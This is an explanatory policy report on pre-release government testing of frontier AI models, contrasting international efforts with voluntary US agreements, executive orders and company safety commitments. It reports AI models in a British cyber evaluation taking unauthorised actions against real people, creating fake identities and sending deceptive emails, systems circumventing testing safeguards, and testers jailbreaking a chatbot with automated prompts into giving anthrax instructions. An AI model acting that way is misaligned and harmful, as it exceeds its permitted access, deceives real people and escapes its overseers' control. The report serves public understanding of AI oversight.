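# Multilateral pre-release testing of high-risk AI models, compared with voluntary company commitments

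## What pre-deployment testing is and how it became an international matter

Pre-deployment testing examines an artificial intelligence model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. Testers look mainly for dangerous capabilities, such as an ability to break into computer networks or to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Developers test their own models, and since late 2023 governments have begun testing them too, mostly through specialised institutes and mostly under agreements that a company may decline or leave. In September 2026 more than twenty political leaders called for mandatory tests before release, independent evaluators, and standards shared by several states.

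### Models, developers and release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The developer is the company that trains it, for example OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, alter it and remove its protections. These three companies keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so they can add a filter, block a customer or withdraw the model if a problem turns up after launch. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights instead. Once people have downloaded them, nobody can recall them, so testing after release can warn people about a problem but cannot undo the release.

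Developers usually release models in stages. Their own staff use a new model first, to write code or run experiments, and may do so for months before any customer sees it. Some models stay at or near that stage. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. If testing were timed to the public launch, a model like Mythos would be tested late or not at all.

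In this report, a "high-risk" system is a frontier model that could contribute to severe harm, regardless of how its buyers use it. The European Union's AI Act uses the term differently, mainly for systems with certain listed uses, such as sorting job applicants or scoring borrowers. Even a simple program that ranks CVs can be high-risk under the Act, though it would not interest the people who test frontier models. The Act deals with the most capable general-purpose models separately, under the label "systemic risk".

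### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a government tester wants to know whether an unreleased model can break into a company's network without human help. The developer gives the tester access to the model, often in a version with weakened safeguards, the trained refusals and filters that stop a model from giving harmful help. A model that refuses to attack a network may still be able to attack one, and the tester wants to measure that ability. Developers frequently provide these weakened versions to American government testers, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice from NIST, the standards agency that houses the US testing centre, CAISI.

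The tester then builds a mock network with a protected file on its last machine. An attempt succeeds if the model retrieves the file within a fixed time. Before starting, the tester sets a threshold, say a success rate of 20%. A model given the same instructions rarely acts the same way twice, so the tester runs twenty attempts, each from an identical starting point. The model retrieves the file in six of them, a success rate of 30%.

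Six successes in twenty attempts is a rate of 30%, which is above the 20% threshold, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 15% to 52%. The true rate could therefore still be below 20%. Sixty successes in two hundred attempts would give the same 30% with an interval of about 24% to 37%, entirely above the threshold. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 0.3 and ten attempts, this is 97%, so an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed is almost certain to succeed with a model that would be too unreliable to make a good office assistant.

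Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's best performance "elicitation". The International Network, a group of government testing bodies, covers elicitation in its first best-practice guidance, which the UK's AI Security Institute described in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance also covers the choice of objectives and benchmarks, the settings and scoring rules that make two evaluations comparable, and the logs an evaluator should keep.

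Crossing the threshold has no automatic consequence, so someone has to decide beforehand what will follow, whether that is stronger safeguards, a delayed launch or another round of tests. INESIA, the French evaluation institute, advises evaluators with limited resources to start by asking which decision the test will inform and what result would change it. Under the US agreements, that decision is largely the company's, since NIST describes the agreements' purpose as information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements".

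Testers also attack a model's safeguards in a separate exercise. The Indian Express described a session in which four experts at the UK institute asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, and the institute reports having found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. Staff pass these findings to the developer, which tries to fix the fault. Capability and safeguard tests belong together because the risk from a dangerous ability depends partly on how strong the safeguards are.

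### Voluntary or binding, national or multilateral

Anybody can run the procedure just described, but governments and companies argue about who must submit to it and under whose rules. A company can leave a voluntary arrangement without legal penalty, while a binding one has the force of law. Either kind may apply within one country or among several.

| | Voluntary | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| **Within one country** | US agreements under which companies give government testers access to unreleased models | Illinois' audit law for AI developers |
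| **Among several countries** | The Paris Call for AI safety and security, November 2026 | The EU AI Act |

The binding examples fit their cells imperfectly. Illinois is one American state, so its law is national only in the sense that no other country takes part. The EU AI Act applies across 27 countries, but they already shared courts and a legislature, which most groups of countries do not. No worldwide treaty requires anyone to test a frontier model before release.

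A law could require every developer to undergo testing and still produce shallower tests than voluntary agreements do. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under voluntary agreements, some on models that remained unreleased, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

### From Bletchley to the International Network

Government testing of frontier models dates from the summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed there to promote safe and trustworthy AI, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*. Britain and the United States also announced the first AI safety institutes, which TIME said were meant to give governments the technical capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. The institutes had no power to regulate and depended on companies to give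 them access to their models.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced company safety commitments and a statement of intent among governments to cooperate on AI safety science. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced a network of AI safety institutes during the summit. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Germany and Italy had signed the statement and were potential members, but in September the US government named Kenya as the final member for the time being.

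The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its members, unchanged as of July 2026, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China signed the Bletchley Declaration and has since formed its own institute, but neither China nor India is a member of the network.

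The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named four areas of work in their mission statement: research on risks, common practices for testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The wording is cautious throughout. Members "plan to work towards" best practices for testing, and this work "may include" joint exercises and the sharing of results from domestic evaluations, "as appropriate". The statement therefore does not require members to share their results. Nor does it give the Network the power to demand a model from a company, inspect a laboratory, block a release or make one member accept another's findings.

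Some of this caution has reasons other than politics. A detailed report on a biological or cyber evaluation can be hazardous, and published test questions can end up in the training data of later models. In 2026, the Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be open about an evaluation's purpose and method but withhold sensitive datasets and techniques for breaking safeguards.

The first joint exercise also differed greatly from the tests governments now ask for. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general academic knowledge, invented statements and performance in several languages. Meta had already published the model's weights, so this was not a pre-deployment test, and it did not cover dangerous capabilities. The exercise was still useful because it showed, according to NIST's fact sheet on the Network's launch (2024), that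 small differences in method could change the results. Any plan for shared testing has to allow for the fact that two institutes running what looks like the same test may get different numbers.

Political interest in severe risks then weakened. At the Paris summit of February 2025, the host government featured France's technology industry prominently, and the United States and Britain both refused to sign the final declaration. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The newsletter Transformer, in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, called the event a reversal of Bletchley and Seoul, though that judgment is partisan.

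In December 2025 the Network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members presented the change as a return to long-term priorities and tied the work to public trust and the adoption of AI. The new name may have signalled a retreat, but the mandate lost little in practice because the Network had never had any powers to give up. Its members continued their methodological work and finished their first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026.

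### The events of 2026

By then demand for outside testing had returned, and Mythos was an early cause. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test the model, and it published findings six days after the announcement. Other governments had to rely on what Anthropic and the British chose to publish. In Germany, people publicly debated whether attackers could use Mythos against the country's banks, and in June the National Security Council decided to create a German institute (Wählisch, 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*). In September, its mandate and what should happen when its researchers find a serious risk were still undecided.

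Also in June, President Trump ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its most advanced models on national security grounds. The company disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in response, The National (2026) reported. The order concerned use, not testing, but it reminded other governments that Washington could cut them off from a model at short notice. Days later, at the G7 summit in France, President Macron welcomed the United States' recognition that such models could be dangerous but criticised its response as "strictly nationalist". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the same meeting that countries needed an international forum to draw up rules, according to SecurityWeek.

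Incidents followed in which AI systems did damage outside the laboratory. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The text, quoted in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026), describes systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems. A model that escapes the limits of a test can do harm before it is released, so a check at the moment of release may come too late. The leaders asked for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and consideration of a new institution under the United Nations. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that twenty-two leaders had endorsed the text, including those of at least five of the Network's ten members.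 The text is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the endorsers.

Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The Network's founding chair, CAISI (renamed CAISSI in 2026), now has a mandate to arrange voluntary agreements with developers and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

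Six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call in Paris on 9 November, agreeing to develop a common evaluation framework that draws on the Network's work, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Of these, only Canada and France hold seats in the Network in their own right. Britain, which coordinates the Network, and the United States, which sent its treasury secretary, attended the meeting but did not sign.

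## Voluntary agreements to share unreleased models with government testers

Britain and the United States stayed out of the Paris Call, but both already test unreleased models under agreements with individual companies. The US government announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the earlier ones to match the Trump administration's priorities. NIST described the agreements in general terms that day but did not reproduce the contracts, so several practical questions remain open.

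### From signature to findings

A company that signs an agreement works mainly with CAISI, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has made the industry's first point of contact in the federal government for testing. The company gives CAISI access to a model before customers can use it. NIST's notice does not specify which models a company has to offer. It also mentions no minimum testing period, so testers may have weeks or only days before a launch. Developers "frequently" supply weakened versions, but this seems to be more a habit than a fixed term of the contract. The agreements also cover joint research and models already on sale, so CAISI can re-examine a model after launch, when its developer may have changed it.

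Staff from other agencies may take part in the tests. They give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes from across government. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which is useful when testers must compare a model's answers with secret information, for instance about weapons design.

The testers share their findings with the company, which may change its product if it wishes. The tests also show officials what the model can do and, in NIST's words, "the state of international AI competition". That last purpose would make CAISI an awkward choice to test models for the rest of the world, because a French or Korean developer would have reason to hesitate before giving an unreleased model to an office that also tracks competition between countries.

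CAISI used to share information about models' capabilities with the public, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, but outsiders now learn very little. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports. It had not resumed by 8 November, when Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) described an office with a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director. Citing two unnamed former officials, the article also said that CAISI officials had begun reporting informally to the White House.

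Going by NIST's description, a company may refuse any part of this. It can decline to sign, hold back a particular model, send only the version with safeguards, or leave a reported fault unfixed, and the notice mentions no penalty. Refusal may still have consequences. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the June 2026 order against Anthropic took the form of export controls, and that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 returned only after the company had worked with the government on security. Officials then worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and on 21 July Google announced that it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. This sequence does not prove that OpenAI or Google cooperated out of fear, but any developer considering a request for access that summer knew that the government could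 take a model off the market even without a testing agreement.

### Britain's agreements

The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models with companies' consent. But its budget is about eight times CAISI's, based on Associated Press figures, and it tells the public more about its tests, including those that go wrong.

In July 2026 the institute's staff ran cybersecurity evaluations of Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and some safety filters switched off. The two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported these figures from the institute's own account. The institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected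 behaviours but could not fully explain why the models had acted against real targets. It began building new network controls and live monitoring. As long as CAISSI publishes nothing, the public would probably not hear from it about a similar failure in an American test.

A developer that shares an unreleased model therefore also risks harm from the tester's mistakes. Neither NIST's notice nor the British account specifies who would have been responsible for the damage if one of these models had broken into a hospital's or bank's computer systems.

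British access to American models has also depended on Washington. The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models before release, and had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Reuters story in The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the account rests on the Telegraph alone. If the report is right, Britain's agreements were vulnerable to objections from a government that had not signed them. Under a treaty guaranteeing access, the American request would at least have breached an obligation.

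### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that opened another route into government testing, alongside the CAISI agreements. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three federal bodies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence; and CISA, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has a consulting role through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, although four weeks earlier NIST had called it the industry's main contact for testing.

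Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, based on a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it. The developer and officials also jointly choose the "trusted partners" who will get early access to the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The procedure would apparently not cover a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology, since the designation depends on cyber capabilities.

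Under the executive order, developers can give the government access to models "for a period of up to 30 days" before the date on which they "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the same reading. Much of the press, and Forlini, instead described the window as up to 30 days before public release, which is a later end point. The order doesn't define "other trusted partners", as lawyers noted in Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

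Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and security firms on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. Under the order's wording, the government's 30 days begin on 1 September and end before any partner has the model. A window tied to public release would begin on 1 November, when the partners had already been using the model for a month. The difference is largest for models such as the first Mythos, which went only to selected organisations. The order doesn't specify a date to count back from if a developer skips the partner stage, though officials would presumably use the launch.

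The order's limit of "up to" thirty days protects companies from a prolonged review, but it sets no minimum, so a developer could offer access for a single weekend and still comply. The clause also does not require a developer to wait for the government's findings, or to act on them, before the partners receive the model. The order sets no date for testing before internal use.

The same section of Trump's order says that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. This clause limits only what officials may do under that section, and a later section preserves the powers that agencies already hold under other laws, so the order does not guarantee that the government will never block a release. The government used export controls against Anthropic's models later the same month.

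### The framework of August

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official announced that the framework had been completed by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, administration staff went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and some smaller companies. Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement. The public has only second-hand accounts of its terms, mostly from unnamed people who knew about the discussions.

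| | Executive Order 14409 | The framework, as Nolan reported it |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Models above a cyber-capability threshold that the NSA's director applies | Closed-source, state-of-the-art models that present a national security risk, with neither quality clearly defined |
| **Open-weight models** | No separate rule | Apparently left out |
| **Length of access** | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release |
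| **Condition of the model** | Not specified | As close to launch-ready as possible |
| **Reviewers** | The "Federal Government" | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| **Handling** | Confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk protections | High-security environments with detailed logs of access |

Testing a nearly finished model is useful because early versions can behave differently from the one that customers get. But it leaves the developer less time to fix a serious fault without moving the launch, and it lets the company use earlier versions internally before any official has examined them. The framework may limit such use. Nolan quoted an Axios report that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, and she took this to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework restricts internal use for up to a month, a restriction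 that does not appear in the order. The quoted words could also describe government employees.

The apparent exclusion of open-weight models divided the companies that make them. Some observers thought it would help developers trying to catch up by giving them fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models because these would seem to have government approval. The exclusion also covers the open-weight releases of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developers whose models, in Nolan's account, worry Washington most. A voluntary American review would have had little influence over these companies anyway.

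The White House has not published the framework. Sources told Axios that officials planned from the start to show it only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026), and CBS News reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In mid-September the government gave the group 132 pages, which were almost entirely redacted and revealed little beyond the names of two officials involved (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

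On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything further. It withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a small news site, that links to the government's letter. One record is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal and noted that it came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The government claimed three exemptions for the seven pages, which broadly protect classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and internal deliberations. The exemption for internal deliberations is hard to reconcile with the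 announcement that the framework was finished, unless the document is a draft or contains legal advice.

Officials have a reasonable case for withholding parts of the framework, because publishing test details can be hazardous. The White House has argued that national security tests may contain classified information. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes its spokesperson as saying that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material either. Secrecy is harder to defend for the basic terms, such as who may take part and what happens to a model during the review.

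Critics object to the secrecy for different reasons. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worries that the framework binds companies too little, objected that rules for such an important technology cannot be both secret and voluntary. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, worries that it binds them too much. He saw "a de facto licensing regime" taking shape in secret, an outcome that the order's own clause excludes. Representative Lori Trahan wanted to put a civilian agency in charge so that Congress and the public could question it, and co-sponsored a bill to do so, the FRONTIER Act. People outside the process cannot tell whether McGuire or Thierer is closer to the truth while the text remains unpublished.

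Foreign governments that want to align their tests with the American ones also have no thresholds or procedures to copy, and they cannot check whether a model that went through the American review met a standard close to their own. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

### The White House Accord and the Joint Commitment

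On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page text, with a further page for signatures. The press calls it both the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its full title joins the two phrases, according to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, but some commentators use only the second, including Londono (2026) in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported.

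The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft did not sign, although it has a testing agreement with CAISI. Two of the signatories, Meta and Nvidia, are not among the five companies whose CAISI agreements the government had announced by May.

The companies promised four levels of control. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, watching for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and so will an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any faults.

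The external auditor is the only outsider who might test a model under the Accord. Suppose a company has a rule that it tests every new model for help with biological weapons. An auditor could confirm that staff ran the test, kept the records and acted on the result without questioning the model, whereas CAISI's evaluators question the model themselves. The Accord doesn't stop a company from asking its auditor to do the same, but it sets no standard for what an auditor must test and names no auditors. None of its four levels involves giving a model to any government or requires the auditor to finish before a release.

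The Accord creates no legal duty or penalty, and no agency supervises it, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The National Law Review's commentary defends the approach on the grounds that companies know things about their systems that regulators do not, detailed technical rules could soon be out of date, and banks and manufacturers already rely on similar independent audits. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the text a positive step in many ways but said it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. The comparison with banking is imperfect because bank auditors work to published standards and regulators can punish a bank that ignores them, while the Accord's signatories have so far promised only to meet and develop standards.

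In October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The Business Times reported that on 9 October the task force declared that developers must report security incidents involving their models, but the newspaper cited no law requiring them to do so.

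The task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed the first dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). SpaceX attended in place of xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies. According to the White House's summary, the auditor will "monitor model safety". That sounds broader than checking whether a company's controls work, but the summary did not explain whether the auditor would test models directly. The companies committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has settled the minimum standards for judging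 its controls.

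## How far companies have kept their voluntary commitments

All six companies that signed the White House Accord had already made safety promises to governments. xAI made its promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the other five made theirs to the Biden White House in 2023. Enough time has passed to check whether the companies kept these promises, where the wording allows it.

### What the companies promised

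According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the first seven companies agreed in July 2023 to "internal and external red-teaming", in which staff and outsiders look for dangerous abilities and try to make a model misbehave. They promised to use independent experts "for all major public releases of new models within scope". The scope covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company did not have to arrange outside testing for a new model that trailed the best one on the market. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the comparison to each signatory's own most advanced model. This covered a new top model from a company behind its competitors, but not a weaker model released beside it.

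The public announcement, quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), placed the testing before release. Neither version set a minimum length for the testing. The companies promised only to "work toward information sharing", not to show governments an unreleased model. An Associated Press story published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The administration described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations.

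The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from a session at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, records that governments and companies "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. People often remember the summit as the moment when companies agreed to hand over their models, which would have been a much stronger commitment. In the statement, governments also accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". Since American companies developed most of the leading models, that wording gave Britain no clear claim to test them.

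Parts of the Seoul commitments are firmer. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more had joined by February 2025. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit that month and to define the level of risk it considered intolerable. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level.

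The Seoul wording on outside testing is weaker. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived by AGORA, the signatories affirm external red-teaming as a current best practice. But they need to consider the results of external evaluations only "as appropriate", and they must explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess their risks. A company could meet the second requirement by stating that no outsiders are involved. Each company also sets its own thresholds and may change its approach later if it publishes its reasons.

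### What the compliance studies measured

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by mid-2024. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

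Eight of the 16 companies received credit for external red-teaming. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although both ranked among the top six overall. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing information with government, based on their 2024 testing agreements.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that hired outside testers without disclosing it would score the same as one that hired nobody. A company can also earn the point with a convincing web page, and nobody checks whether the work behind it was any good. The overall scores also mix very different things. For example, fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they didn't make models that produce either.

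Small scoring decisions can also change the averages. Wang and colleagues give the average for protecting model weights as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which is listed with a score of zero in the text and full marks in the tables. The study remains the most careful public check of the 2023 promises, but it cannot show whether any company behaved differently because it had signed.

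The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and relies more on judgment. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Their evidence, gathered up to 3 June 2026, came from public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. The risk assessment grade covers what companies did rather than what they had promised, but outside testing before release is only one of its six indicators.

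| | Wang and colleagues: overall score | Wang and colleagues: credit for external red-teaming | Future of Life Institute: overall grade | Future of Life Institute: risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 83.3% | Yes | C | C+ |
| **Anthropic** | 80.0% | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| **Google / Google DeepMind** | 76.7% | Yes | C | C+ |
| **Microsoft** | 73.3% | No | Not graded | Not graded |
| **Meta** | 66.7% | Yes | D+ | D+ |
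| **Amazon** | 66.7% | No | Not graded | Not graded |
| **xAI** | Not a signatory | Not a signatory | F | D- |
| **Mistral** | Not a signatory | Not a signatory | F | F |

The columns are based on different standards, so they don't show a decline from 2024 to 2026. Wang and colleagues measured companies against the White House text, while the Future of Life Institute's panel used its own, stricter idea of adequate safety, which includes a plan for existential risk.

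The Institute also campaigns on AI policy, and some of its indicators reflect that. Companies gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, neither of which is much evidence of how they test models. Mistral, which came last and did not answer the survey, told AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes the weights of its models, so its objection is fair for some of the safeguards that closed developers rely on. But the objection would not explain a low mark for pre-release testing, which matters more for open-weight models.

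### Broken and disputed promises

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check, because it had a deadline and anyone can see whether the document exists. The Future of Life Institute graded seven of the original 16 signatories. Five of them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, had published frameworks. Z.ai, which signed at Seoul as Zhipu.ai, still had none about sixteen months after the deadline, so on that evidence it broke its promise. The institute's panel told Mistral to publish a "full" framework, which leaves it unclear whether Mistral had a partial one. The other nine original signatories, including Samsung and IBM, were not graded, so these figures are not a compliance rate for the whole group.

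A company can publish a safety framework that lacks important parts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, includes conditions for halting deployment and for halting development in its list of elements. The Future of Life Institute's panel saw no procedure at xAI that connected a crossed threshold to a decision about release. If that is right, xAI published a framework but did not keep its related promise to set out what it would do when a model became too dangerous.

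The dispute over British testers' access is harder to settle. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given the UK institute the pre-release access they had agreed to at Bletchley. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. Two months later, Anthropic gave the UK institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch.

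When Computer Weekly asked the British government about the missing access, its spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". In the published Bletchley statement, the companies only recognised the importance of collaborating, so they did not break any commitment in it. They may have promised more in private.

Google faced a similar accusation over Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released the model on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a report describing a model's abilities, limits and test results. The company told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. It published a short card about three weeks after the release. In August, TIME reported that sixty British parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google answered that it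 was honouring them and that outside testers, including the British institute, had examined the model. According to TIME, the institute received the model only after the March release.

The critics have the stronger case on substance, since people were using the model for weeks before they could read how Google had tested it. Their case is weaker on the wording of the commitments. Seoul's signatories promised public transparency but set no date for it, and they did not promise to give the British institute a model before launch. The White House commitments required a report on every significant public release within scope, but also set no deadline. Neither text prevents a company from getting around such a promise by calling a widely available model "experimental".

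Vague wording also protects companies that shorten their tests. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI said that automation had made its evaluations more efficient and that it was confident in its methods. Automation can save a lot of time on large sets of standard questions, but it helps less when testers need to explore an unfamiliar model and follow up on anything odd. OpenAI had never promised a minimum testing period, so nobody could show that it had broken its word.

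### Promises rewritten

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, links a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the company should have in place. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor and Transformer. The new policy relies instead on published plans for safety work, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports about the company's models.

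Anthropic gave competition as its reason. It argued that if it stopped alone while less careful developers continued, the world would not be safer and might be less safe. The argument is reasonable, but it applies equally to every other company near the frontier, and if they all accept it, none will stop first. The argument also applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the original promise and rivals were already close behind.

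Anthropic changed the policy openly, which the Seoul commitments allow, so "rewritten" is a fairer description than "broken". But the change is still in tension with Anthropic's promise at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds. That promise has no exception for when a competitor is close. Anthropic would breach it by going ahead with such a model because a rival was near, though outsiders might struggle to prove the breach, since Anthropic sets the thresholds and can move them.

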